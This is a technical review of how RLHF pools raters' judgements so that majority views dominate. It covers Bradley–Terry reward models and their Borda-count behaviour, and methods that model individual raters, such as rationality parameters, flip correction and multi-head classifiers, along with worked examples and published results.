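# Modelling individual raters to counter majority rule in RLHF: methods and evidence

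## How pooled feedback lets the majority win

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on judgements of its answers by people called raters (also annotators, labelers or evaluators). Developers turned to it because people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write rules for one. Raters often disagree, but standard RLHF merges their judgements into one score per answer, so a rater who disagrees with most of the others has little effect on the model. Casper, Davies and colleagues call this the majority-rule problem in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Several research groups have tried to ease it by predicting each rater's judgements separately and combining the predictions afterwards, if at all.

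### The three steps

RLHF starts with raters reading a prompt and two or more responses from the model, and marking which is better. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do this for its InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yielded six to 36 pairs. Most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, to save money.

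Next, developers train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number representing how much people would like the response.

The last step trains the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy at this stage. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score well. Raters take no part in this step, so the policy gets information about people's wishes only through the single number the reward model gives each response.

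### A loss with no place for the rater

Raters supply comparisons and the reward model must supply numbers, so developers need an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

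Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training then looks for the rewards that make the recorded judgements as likely as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the response the rater preferred, y_l is the response the rater rejected, and θ denotes the reward model's weights. The loss falls as the model scores preferred responses further above rejected ones.

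Each term in the sum includes a prompt, a winner and a loser, but not the rater who judged them. Shuffling the raters' names among the judgements would therefore leave the fitted reward model unchanged. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for information, such as the rater's identity, that affects the judgement but is not an input to the reward model.

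Suppose 60% of raters favour answer A and pick it with probability 0.9, while the other 40% favour B and pick it with probability 0.9. The 10% slips stand for haste and inattention. If every rater judges the pair equally often, the share of judgements for A is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of log(0.58 / 0.42), or about 0.32, reproduces this share. The fitted model matches the pooled data exactly, but it describes a single rater who wavers, even though every rater in the example has a firm preference.

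A crowd of identical people who each chose A 58% of the time would produce the same pooled data as the divided crowd. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work connecting RLHF to voting theory, discusses a similar ambiguity, in which one comparison per rater cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing camps. Two comparisons per rater can be enough, under mild conditions on how preferences are structured. In the example, someone from the divided crowd who judged the same pair twice would give the same answer 82% of the time, compared with 51% for someone from the identical crowd. Using this difference requires knowing that both judgements came from the same person, and the pooled loss discards that information.

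### From a narrow lead to every answer

B received 42% of the judgements, so its reward is only slightly lower than A's. But once the policy is trained to maximise expected reward, the minority's share no longer affects the outcome. If the policy gives A with probability p, its expected reward is p × r(A) + (1 − p) × r(B). Since r(A) is larger, this sum is greatest at p = 1, so the policy gives A every time, however small the gap. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a 51% to 49% split in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, and call the result almost trivial to prove. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that such a policy is also unstable, because near a tie a few changed judgements flip it from always giving one answer to always giving the other.

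Developers do not in fact maximise reward alone. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, measured by a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the starting model. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, then β = 1 leads to A 58% of the time, which happens to match the pooled judgements. With β = 0.1 the figure is 96%. If the starting model instead favoured B four to one, the same two penalties would lead to A 26% and 86% of the time. The outcome thus depends on the strength of the penalty and on the habits of the starting model, which developers have not yet trained on the raters' comparisons. Xiao and colleagues show that in extreme cases minority preferences all but vanish, which they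 call preference collapse, and that a reward model representing human preferences perfectly would not prevent it.

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the policy gives each answer as often as the reward model implies. On two fairly small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, it reduced the mismatch between policy and reward model by 29% and 41%. This addresses collapse but not pooling. In the example, a policy that matched the reward model perfectly would give everyone A 58% of the time, so the 40% camp would still get the answer they dislike more than half the time.

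### Why "majority rule" is shorthand

With two answers and equally careful raters, the pooled reward does favour whichever answer the majority prefers. With three it need not. Suppose 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone judges each pair according to their ranking. A now beats each rival head to head by 60 to 40. The average win rates come out differently:

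| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

A pooled Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these data, with every pair sampled equally often, ranks B first, which is the minority's first choice. With A's reward set at 0, B's is about 0.31 and C's about −1.24. The model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although only 40% of raters prefer B to A. B gains because no rater puts it last, whereas 40% put A last.

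Ranking options by their average win rate is the Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that preference learning with hidden context, different raters included, orders answers exactly as the Borda count does. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, its slope with respect to each answer's reward is zero, and working out that slope gives, for every answer y,

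average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average observed win rate of y.

The left side increases with r(y), so a higher average win rate always goes with a higher reward. The equation is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently.

The winner therefore depends on which other answers are in the pool. If C, which no rater ranks first, is removed from the example, A wins. A also wins if C stays and three paraphrases of A are added, with raters indifferent between the four versions, because each version of A then has an average win rate of 0.54 and B has 0.52. Language models produce paraphrases easily, which is why Halpern and colleagues treat near-duplicates as a practical weakness of pooled rewards. Data cleaning can also change the voting rule. Some developers collect several labels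 per pair and keep only the majority's verdict before fitting. This replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win and puts A first in the example. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give a case of 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting rules produce three different winners. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that training objectives for preference data implement a voting rule even when their designers meant to stay neutral about how to combine people's views.

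The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable reward for every answer. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, list the ways in which real RLHF differs from an election. Raters see only a sample of the endless possible responses, there is no guarantee about which rater judges which pair, and the reward model must also score responses that no one has judged. This last requirement can itself cause errors, because one set of weights produces all the scores, and fitting some comparisons well can worsen the fit on others. Halpern and colleagues describe constructed cases in which a reward model ranks two answers in the opposite order from every rater. The proof does not establish how often this happens in practice.

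### Strength of feeling

A comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most say they don't want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 unit of benefit from the extra text, while the other 20% gain 10. The average effect of mentioning the grant is then 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, even though users vote four to one against it. A better fitting method would not fix this, because the same paper proves that comparisons alone, however many one collects, cannot in general show how answers rank by average benefit.

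Some projects have asked raters how strongly they prefer a response but made little use of the answers. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight.

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn, however, that favouring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that the pooled reward ranks answers by their average benefit when the differences between raters behave like random noise, independent and identically distributed across answers. The case against pooling therefore depends on how much of the disagreement is not noise.

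Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of pooling on reward models trained on Anthropic's dataset, in which raters judged helpfulness in one half and harmlessness in the other. They trained one model on each half and one on both, then measured how often each preferred a harmful response to a safe one on prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. The helpfulness model did so 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7%, and the pooled model 25.1%. The hidden context here was the instruction the raters had received, not who they were, so the experiment is good evidence that one score ends up between two conflicting standards, but weaker evidence about people with different values.

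### How often raters disagree

Casper and colleagues collected agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three RLHF projects. Two people choosing at random would agree on half of all pairs, so these rates leave considerable room for disagreement. The rates compare different groups, though. In the Anthropic project, researchers agreed 63% of the time with crowdworkers, who had been selected for the quality of their writing rather than for agreement. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained their raters to judge summaries as the researchers did, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports 77% agreement between the two groups. The researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. For InstructGPT, the contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

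If every comparison were equally contested, 73% agreement would mean that about 84% of judgements fell on one side and 16% on the other. Real data will mix many easy pairs with some that split raters almost evenly, and an average agreement rate doesn't show which pairs those are.

Agreement rates also don't show why people disagreed. Part of the reason can be the question they were asked. When *Safe RLHF* (2023) asked crowdworkers for one overall preference, agreement was 61.65%. When it asked about helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% and 66.53%. Subject matter also affects agreement. Student annotators for the reward-model benchmark *RMB* (2024) agreed 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness.

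### What modelling raters separately could change

Casper and colleagues object to treating all this disagreement as noise, an approach under which "the majority wins". They list three kinds of remedy: modelling several evaluators explicitly (Gordon and colleagues, 2021 and 2022; Davani and colleagues, 2022; Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022; Barnett and colleagues, 2023), tuning models to individuals (Kumar and colleagues, 2021), and combining preferences in a more sophisticated way (Noothigattu and colleagues, 2018). This report covers those seven works and the rater-specific reward models that followed them.

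The survey concludes that these methods can ease the majority-rule problem, but that no method can align one AI system to groups whose views conflict. That limit matters when people must share an answer. In the A and B example, a system that knows which group each user belongs to can give each user the answer they prefer. A website deciding whether to remove a comment has to make one decision for everybody, so when readers disagree, some will be overruled even if the website knows every reader's opinion. Casper and colleagues compare this with democracies, which also fail to satisfy everyone but which people tend to accept more readily than the alternatives. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, published a year before the survey, suggests models that can be conditioned on the preferences of particular groups. It adds that such models might still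 affect the wider society, which would leave hard decisions about whose preferences to use.

Tests of these methods often use three measures. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match what the person said. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of items flagged by the model that people also flagged) and recall (the share of items flagged by people that the model also flagged). Mean absolute error is the average distance between predicted and actual ratings, in points on the rating scale.

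F1 is useful when one label is rare. If 5 comments in 100 are toxic, a classifier that labels none of them toxic has an accuracy of 95% but an F1 of zero. Accuracy can also mislead when raters differ. OpenAI split its InstructGPT contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the judgements of contractors in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%. The small drop suggests that the models generalise to new contractors of the same kind, but both figures are averages over people, which can hide low accuracy for a minority. In the A and B example, a pooled model always predicts A and is right 58% of the time overall, but 90% of the time for the larger camp and 10% for the smaller. A model given each rater's camp would reach 90% for both.

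## Telling real disagreement from unreliable rating

Developers see raters' judgements but not the reasons behind them. In the A and B example, someone who picks B where most people pick A may have slipped, may have clicked without reading, or may consistently prefer B. It makes sense to discount a careless vote, which reveals little about what anyone wants, but discounting a sincere vote for B brings back the majority rule that modelling raters individually is meant to reduce. Every method that models raters individually therefore depends on some assumption about why they differ.

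### Estimating what a rater would usually say

One way to tell a slip from an opinion is to ask the same person again. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, define a rater's primary label for an item as the label that person would give most often if they judged it many times, attentively and without remembering earlier answers. Any other answer from that person is a flip. If f is the chance of a flip on a yes-or-no question, two answers from one rater differ when exactly one of them is a flip. The rate r at which people contradict themselves is then

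$$r = 2f(1-f), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

Ideally f would have a separate value for every rater and item, but estimating these would take far more repeated questions than real datasets contain. The researchers therefore pooled repeats across items with similar levels of disagreement, expecting people to waver more over borderline comments than over blatant ones. Their main test case was a dataset from Jigsaw, a Google unit, with 1.8 million online comments, each labelled toxic or not by four to ten people, and 100,696 repeat judgements. For comments where 55% to 60% of labels were "toxic", raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes f about 0.176.

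The next step removes the flips from the observed split. If a share p* of raters have "toxic" as their primary label, the share of toxic labels in the data is p = p*(1 − f) + (1 − p*)f. Solving for p* gives

$$p^* = \frac{p-f}{1-2f}$$

If six of ten raters called a comment toxic, p* is (0.6 − 0.176) / 0.648, or about 0.65. The 60–40 split becomes roughly 65–35, so most of the disagreement remains. If f is larger than the minority's share, the method sets that share to zero, and the result is the same as an ordinary majority vote.

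Because f describes a group of comments, the method estimates how much disagreement is noise but doesn't identify which raters cause it. For datasets with no repeats, Gordon and colleagues set f to the error rate of singular value decomposition, a technique from recommender systems that predicts each rater's labels from those of people with similar habits. They acknowledge that this handles outliers badly, because a person's stable opinion counts as noise if no group shares it. On the Jigsaw data, singular value decomposition gave an average flip rate of 16.3%, compared with 12.2% from repeats.

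To check the method, they used 2,662 cases in which one person had labelled the same comment at least three times, and treated that person's most frequent answer as the primary label. They then applied the correction to one answer per person. Compared with using the raw labels, this brought accuracy 27% closer to the value computed from primary labels and ROC AUC, the standard measure for this task, 36% closer, so most of the gap remained.

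### Rescoring classifiers against individuals

ROC AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best published model for the Jigsaw task had reached 0.95, measured against the majority label for each comment.

Gordon and colleagues replaced that single label with ten draws from the corrected split, so a classifier gets credit only from the people who agree with it. They then scored a hypothetical classifier, the oracle, that always gives the majority's label. It scores 1.0 on the usual test and 0.73 on the new one. The often-quoted fall from 0.95 to 0.73 therefore compares a different classifier's score with the oracle's, but the score of a neural network the team trained fell by a similar amount, from 0.973 to 0.726.

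The oracle's recall was 0.494, so about half of the individual opinions that a comment was toxic were about comments that most raters considered acceptable. The paper presents the oracle's scores as the best any classifier could achieve. This is true of accuracy, because siding with the majority maximises it, but a classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic could have a higher ROC AUC. The oracle's ROC AUC of 0.73 is therefore better read as the score of majority rule.

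The oracle did much better on tasks where people mostly see the same thing:

| Task | Measure | Oracle against raw individual labels | Oracle after removing flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of news articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Meaning of a word in a sentence | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |
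| Object in a photograph | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |

The credibility figure comes from only 50 articles and uses the fallback estimate of f, which tends to overstate the oracle's performance. Even so, a perfect predictor of the majority's view would contradict more than a third of raters' stable opinions.

Rescoring exposes this problem but does not reduce it. Each rater counts equally, so the quickest way to raise the adjusted score is to fit the largest group better, a risk the paper calls the tyranny of the majority. Some of the same researchers later built the jury method, which predicts individual raters' labels.

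### A rationality parameter for each rater

Two of the reward-learning papers that Casper and colleagues list as remedies for majority rule start from reliability. They call raters "teachers" and give each one a rationality parameter, β, inside the Bradley–Terry formula. For rater k,

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_k\,[\,r(A)-r(B)\,]\big)$$

A rater with β = 0 chooses at random, β = 1 gives the ordinary formula, and raters with a higher β pick the answer with the higher reward more reliably. Only β has the subscript k, because both papers assume that all raters share one reward function r and differ only in how reliably they report it.

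Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let β vary with the question as well as the person, since someone may judge one topic well and another poorly. They simulated four raters with different specialities and trained agents on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. The learner picked either a random rater or the one with the highest β for the pair being compared. Choosing the specialist raised the average final score from 396 to 756 on the pole task and from 259 to 890 on the walking task. Each average covers only five runs, and scores on the pole task varied widely. The learner also knew the true β values, which, as the paper says, would not be possible with real people.

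Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, give each rater a fixed, known β and ask who is worth consulting. Their learner describes every item by a few features and values it at **w** · φ, where φ lists the features and **w** holds the weights to be learned. It keeps a probability distribution over **w** and proceeds as follows:

1. It draws two items at random.
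2. For each rater, it computes how its beliefs would change after either possible answer, and how much error it should expect to remain on average.
3. It asks the rater with the lowest expected error and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

A less rational rater is often the best one to ask, because the frequency of their mistakes helps show how much better one item is than the other. A perfectly rational rater picks the better item, A, whether it is slightly better or far better. A rater with β = 1 picks A 52% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and 88% of the time when it is 2. The learner therefore tends to ask highly rational raters first, to find out which item is better, and less rational ones later, to find out by how much.

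In the experiment, 21 simulated raters with β from 0 to 4 compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered to vegans. Each run had 100 questions, and the experiment was repeated with 100 different sets of true weights. This rule beat always asking the most rational rater, asking one at random, and always asking a rater with β = 1. Barnett and colleagues also prove that the learner's beliefs converge on the true weights if every β is positive and finite.

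The proof needs a single set of true weights. If some diners love spicy food and others hate it, the same learner would infer from their split that spiciness hardly matters. Barnett and colleagues leave raters with different reward functions to future work, giving taste in restaurants as an example. The earlier paper, by Daniels-Koch and Freedman, is less explicit about this assumption. It defines expertise as judging reliably by one's own underlying preferences, but its equations contain one "true" reward, and its experiments measure success against that reward. A follow-up, *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* by Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), adds a cost for each question and a way to estimate β. It states explicitly that raters share one utility function and that combining different values is beyond its scope.

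The methods in both papers on the list can thus make a pooled reward more accurate when raters differ in skill, but they cannot represent raters who want different things.

### How a consistent dissenter comes to look careless

Suppose three people each judge 100 pairs of answers, and in every pair the shared reward is 1 higher for one answer than for the other. Ruth follows the shared reward in 90 pairs and slips in 10. Paul pays little attention and follows it in 60 pairs, scattered at random. Ines also follows it in 60 pairs, all of them routine. The other 40 concern medical advice, where the shared reward favours gentle answers and she always prefers blunt ones.

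Each person's best-fitting β is the natural logarithm of the ratio of pairs followed to pairs not followed. Ruth's is log(90/10), or 2.20. Paul's and Ines's are both log(60/40), or 0.41.

The low β then weakens Ines's influence. When a rater votes against the shared reward, the pull of that vote on the estimated gap is β times the probability the model gave to the opposite vote. This is 2.20 × 0.9 = 1.98 for Ruth and 0.41 × 0.6 = 0.24 for Ines, so a vote for bluntness from Ines has about an eighth of the pull of the same vote from Ruth. If β varied by topic, Ines would get a high β on routine pairs but a β of zero on medical ones, because she votes against the shared reward on every medical pair and β cannot be negative. Her medical votes would then have no effect on the estimate, even though medicine is the only subject on which she disagrees with the shared reward.

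Asking Ines and Paul the same questions again would tell them apart. Ines would give the same answers, while Paul would repeat his only 52% of the time. Agreement with the shared reward cannot reveal this difference, and the shared reward depends on who was in the pool. If the developer had hired mostly people like Ines, the shared reward would have favoured bluntness, and Ruth would have looked unreliable on medical advice.

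The assumption of one reward persists in later work. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts β to reduce the weight of biased judgements, again to get closer to one true reward. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes a separate β for each rater as a common approach and argues that deciding what to estimate is the harder problem.

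### Filters, repeats and their blind spots

Tools for cleaning crowdsourced labels can make the same mistake. MACE, a widely used one, estimates how likely each rater is to give the correct label, and assumes that each item has only one. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 raters, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority that sincerely disagreed with the rest on some items. MACE's estimates of the raters' competence correlated at 0.58 with their true competence. The researchers' own model, which allows one correct label per group, reached 0.81.

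That model only works if each rater's group is known, and it still can't distinguish a dissenter within a group from a poor rater. It also needs many labels when a group is small. With five labels per item, it recovered the views of a minority making up 30% of raters with 92% accuracy, but it would have needed more than 15 for a 10% minority. On real data, it improved predictions of what people find polite but made no significant difference for what they find offensive. Groups may never explain all disagreement. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which covers four datasets on toxicity and hate speech, reports some polarisation that no possible grouping of raters accounts for.

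Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested MACE and two other filters on real people, using two datasets whose creators had already identified the spammers. The filters often removed people who disagreed and left spammers in. In a survey of 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone would have. The researchers recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters with such filters.

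Most spammers in their data answered much like everyone else, and the few who stood out tended to give the same answer over and over. Such repetition is a problem for the test-retest approach too, since a person who always clicks "No" never contradicts themselves.

Sincere raters often contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a person in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, who had scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, 16.7% of paired ratings of prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points.

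Dropping the inconsistent raters from PluriHarms would raise its average harm rating, because the more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Filtering out the least consistent people also reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link between consistency and higher ratings may be partly mechanical, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model. They also note that consistency checks don't detect raters who interpret the question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, both can be perfectly consistent, and the remedy is a clearer question.

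### When both answers are acceptable

Two raters can also choose different answers when neither is mistaken and each would accept the other's choice. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. Malaya gained independence in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, so either year can be a reasonable answer. If raters must pick one, the data will show a conflict even among people who would have accepted both. The deconvolution would count it as a flip if a person picked 1957 one day and 1963 the next. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their score gives a classifier no credit for a rater's second choice, even if the rater would have been content with it.

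Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject three responses to each of 107 prompts on locally contested subjects, with three people judging each prompt. In 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more judges. This is close to what chance would produce, since participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting at random at that rate would give about 80%. Participants' written reasons are better evidence. For a prompt about whether a private company should use Malay, all three judges accepted a pragmatic answer about corporate practice, and two of them also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and office norms.

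## One model with a separate output for each rater

Merging labels before training can leave a pooled model learning from near-identical posts with opposite labels, even when every rater is sincere, attentive and consistent. Suppose a pool of 18 raters includes six who consider a certain phrase hateful and 12 who do not, and three raters drawn at random judge each post. The majority of the three will call a post with that phrase hateful about 25% of the time. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) raises this problem and proposes classifiers that predict each rater's label and merge the predictions at the end.

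A classifier with a separate output for each rater can learn the habits of a consistent dissenter like Ines because, unlike the methods built on a rationality parameter, it doesn't assume that all raters share one right answer. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, trace the idea to statistical work on machine translation from 2013 and to neural networks from 2018. Later studies often compare their methods with the version by Davani and colleagues, who tested it on yes-or-no labels for hate speech and emotions but not in a reward model.

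### Three designs

The pooled baseline and all three multi-rater designs start from BERT, a pretrained language model from Google that turns a post into a vector of 768 numbers. The baseline adds one output layer to BERT and learns the majority label. The multi-rater designs differ in how much the raters share:

- The ensemble trains a complete copy of BERT for each rater on that rater's labels alone.
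- The multi-label model has one copy of BERT and one output layer, which produces a probability for every rater at once.
- The multi-task model has one copy of BERT and a separate output layer for each rater, called a head, which produces one probability for "hateful" and one for "not hateful".

In the two shared designs, BERT learns from all raters' labels which features of a text matter, and each rater's own weights determine how much those features count for that rater.

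The multi-label and multi-task models are more alike than their names suggest. If **h** is the post's vector, and **u** and **v** are the weights in rater j's head for the two answers, the head's probability of "hateful" is (leaving out constant terms)

$$p_j = \frac{e^{u_j \cdot h}}{e^{u_j \cdot h} + e^{v_j \cdot h}} = \sigma\big((u_j - v_j)\cdot h\big)$$

The multi-label model computes σ(**w** · **h**) with one set of weights **w** per rater, so the two designs can represent exactly the same raters. Any difference in their results must come from training.

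### Training on a mostly empty table

Davani and colleagues used the Gab Hate Corpus, which holds 27,665 posts from the social network Gab and labels from 18 raters. A table with a row for each post and a column for each rater would have 497,970 cells, but the corpus has only 86,529 labels, so 83% of the cells are empty. The loss skips them. In the general form that Xu and Jurgens give, it is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \sum_{j \in A_i} \ell\big(y_{ij},\, p_j(x_i)\big)$$

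Here A_i is the set of raters who labelled post i, y_ij is the label rater j gave it, and ℓ is the penalty for a poor prediction, usually minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's label. Suppose raters 2 and 7 called a post hateful, rater 11 did not, and their heads gave "hateful" probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The loss for the post is −log 0.8 − log 0.6 − log 0.7, or about 1.09. The other 15 heads add nothing to the sum, so training on this post doesn't change their weights. It does change the shared copy of BERT, which affects the later predictions of all 18 heads.

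Once trained, the model predicts how every rater would label a post, including raters who never saw it. Davani and colleagues take the majority of all 18 predictions as the final answer and compare it with the majority vote of the roughly three people who labelled the post.

### Results on hate speech and emotions

They ran five rounds of five-fold cross-validation, in which a model trains on four-fifths of the posts and predicts the rest. Training times are for one fold.

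| Model | Precision, majority label | Recall, majority label | F1, majority label | F1, individual labels | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled baseline | 49.53 | 68.78 | 57.32 | – | 20.5 |
| Ensemble | 63.98 | 46.09 | 53.54 | 60.94 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 66.02 | 50.16 | 56.94 | 60.65 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task | 59.03 | 59.98 | 59.49 | 63.20 | 22.3 |

The multi-task model beat the baseline by about two points at predicting the majority label, the task the baseline was trained for, and took less than two extra minutes to train. Its score also varied less between rounds, with a standard deviation of 0.2 against 1.2. The ensemble scored lowest on this task, probably because the raters differed greatly in how many posts they had labelled, which left some copies of BERT with little training data.

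Some of the multi-task model's lead may come from flagging fewer posts than the baseline. For every 100 posts that the majority considered hateful, the baseline flagged about 139, the multi-task model 102 and the ensemble 72. A developer could make the baseline flag fewer posts by raising its cutoff. The baseline and the multi-task model disagreed on 1,945 posts, and the multi-task model was right on about two-thirds of them, mostly harmless posts that the baseline had flagged. One of these posts asked whether "the democrats" were "guilty of treason". One rater in four had called it hateful, as did seven of the multi-task model's 18 heads.

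The second dataset, GoEmotions, contains Reddit comments that 82 raters had labelled for emotions. Davani and colleagues treated six of the emotions as separate yes-or-no tasks. On the full data the multi-task model led on only two. They then repeated the test with the 53 raters who had given more than 1,000 labels each, and it led on four:

| Emotion | Baseline, 82 raters | Multi-task, 82 raters | Baseline, 53 raters | Multi-task, 53 raters |
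|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 40.38 | 39.01 | 41.95 | 42.75 |
| Disgust | 38.79 | 38.31 | 37.72 | 35.77 |
| Fear | 58.96 | 54.97 | 57.68 | 58.58 |
| Joy | 47.80 | 49.53 | 47.45 | 46.26 |
| Sadness | 49.22 | 50.36 | 47.55 | 48.00 |
| Surprise | 40.96 | 38.97 | 39.44 | 40.22 |

These are F1 scores on the majority label, with standard deviations between 1.2 and 6.4 points, so the ranges overlap in almost every comparison. Averaged over the six emotions, the baseline leads 46.0 to 45.2 with all the raters, and the two models tie at 45.3 with the smaller group. Four wins out of six therefore don't show a clear difference between the models.

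A rater's head can fail when that rater has supplied few labels. On average, raters marked fear in 1.6% of comments, so someone with 1,000 labels would supply about 16 examples and someone with 100 would supply one or two. Six of the 82 raters had fewer than 100 training labels, and some heads had no positive examples. Dropping 29 raters made the comparison fairer to the multi-task model, but it also removed more than a third of the people whose views the method was supposed to preserve.

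### Whether heads predict individuals better

Separate heads do no harm, since they match the majority label as well as a pooled model does. The case for them as a remedy for majority rule depends on whether they also predict individual raters better. The original paper reports an F1 of 63.20 for the multi-task model on individual labels, but no baseline score on the same labels. The baseline's score of 57.32 is for a different task, as Davani and colleagues point out.

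In *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) filled the gap on three other datasets. They also tested their own method, which replaces the heads with rater vectors, a short list of learned numbers for each rater. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", and are not comparable with those above.

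| Dataset | Raters | Labels per rater | Average over raters: pooled | Heads | Rater vectors | All labels together: pooled | Heads | Rater vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 819 | 60 | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 | 72.0 | 74.2 | 77.4 |
| Irony | 74 | 192 | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 | 60.2 | 66.8 | 66.2 |
| Toxic tweets | 334 | 35 | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 | 72.0 | 77.7 | 80.0 |

The heads do better than the pooled model on all three datasets when every label counts equally, but worse on all three when every rater counts equally. Prolific raters explain part of this, since they supply most of the labels and have the best-trained heads. They can't explain the irony results, because those 74 raters labelled similar numbers of texts. A likelier reason there is that each head quickly learns how often its rater says "ironic". This helps when labels from strict and lenient raters are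 scored together, but it does little to predict which texts a given rater will call ironic.

Mokhberian and colleagues also compared accuracy for the quarter of raters who agreed least with the majority with accuracy for everyone else. On toxic tweets, the gap was 0.20 for the pooled model and 0.04 for the separate heads. On offensive tweets, it was 0.14 and 0.07. This is the most direct evidence that separate heads help dissenters, although the gap can also shrink because accuracy falls for the other raters. When they instead compared the quarter of raters with the fewest labels with everyone else, the heads had the larger gap on offensive tweets, at 0.14 against 0.03 for the pooled model. Separate heads help dissenters who have labelled a lot, but the pooled model may be better for those who have labelled little.

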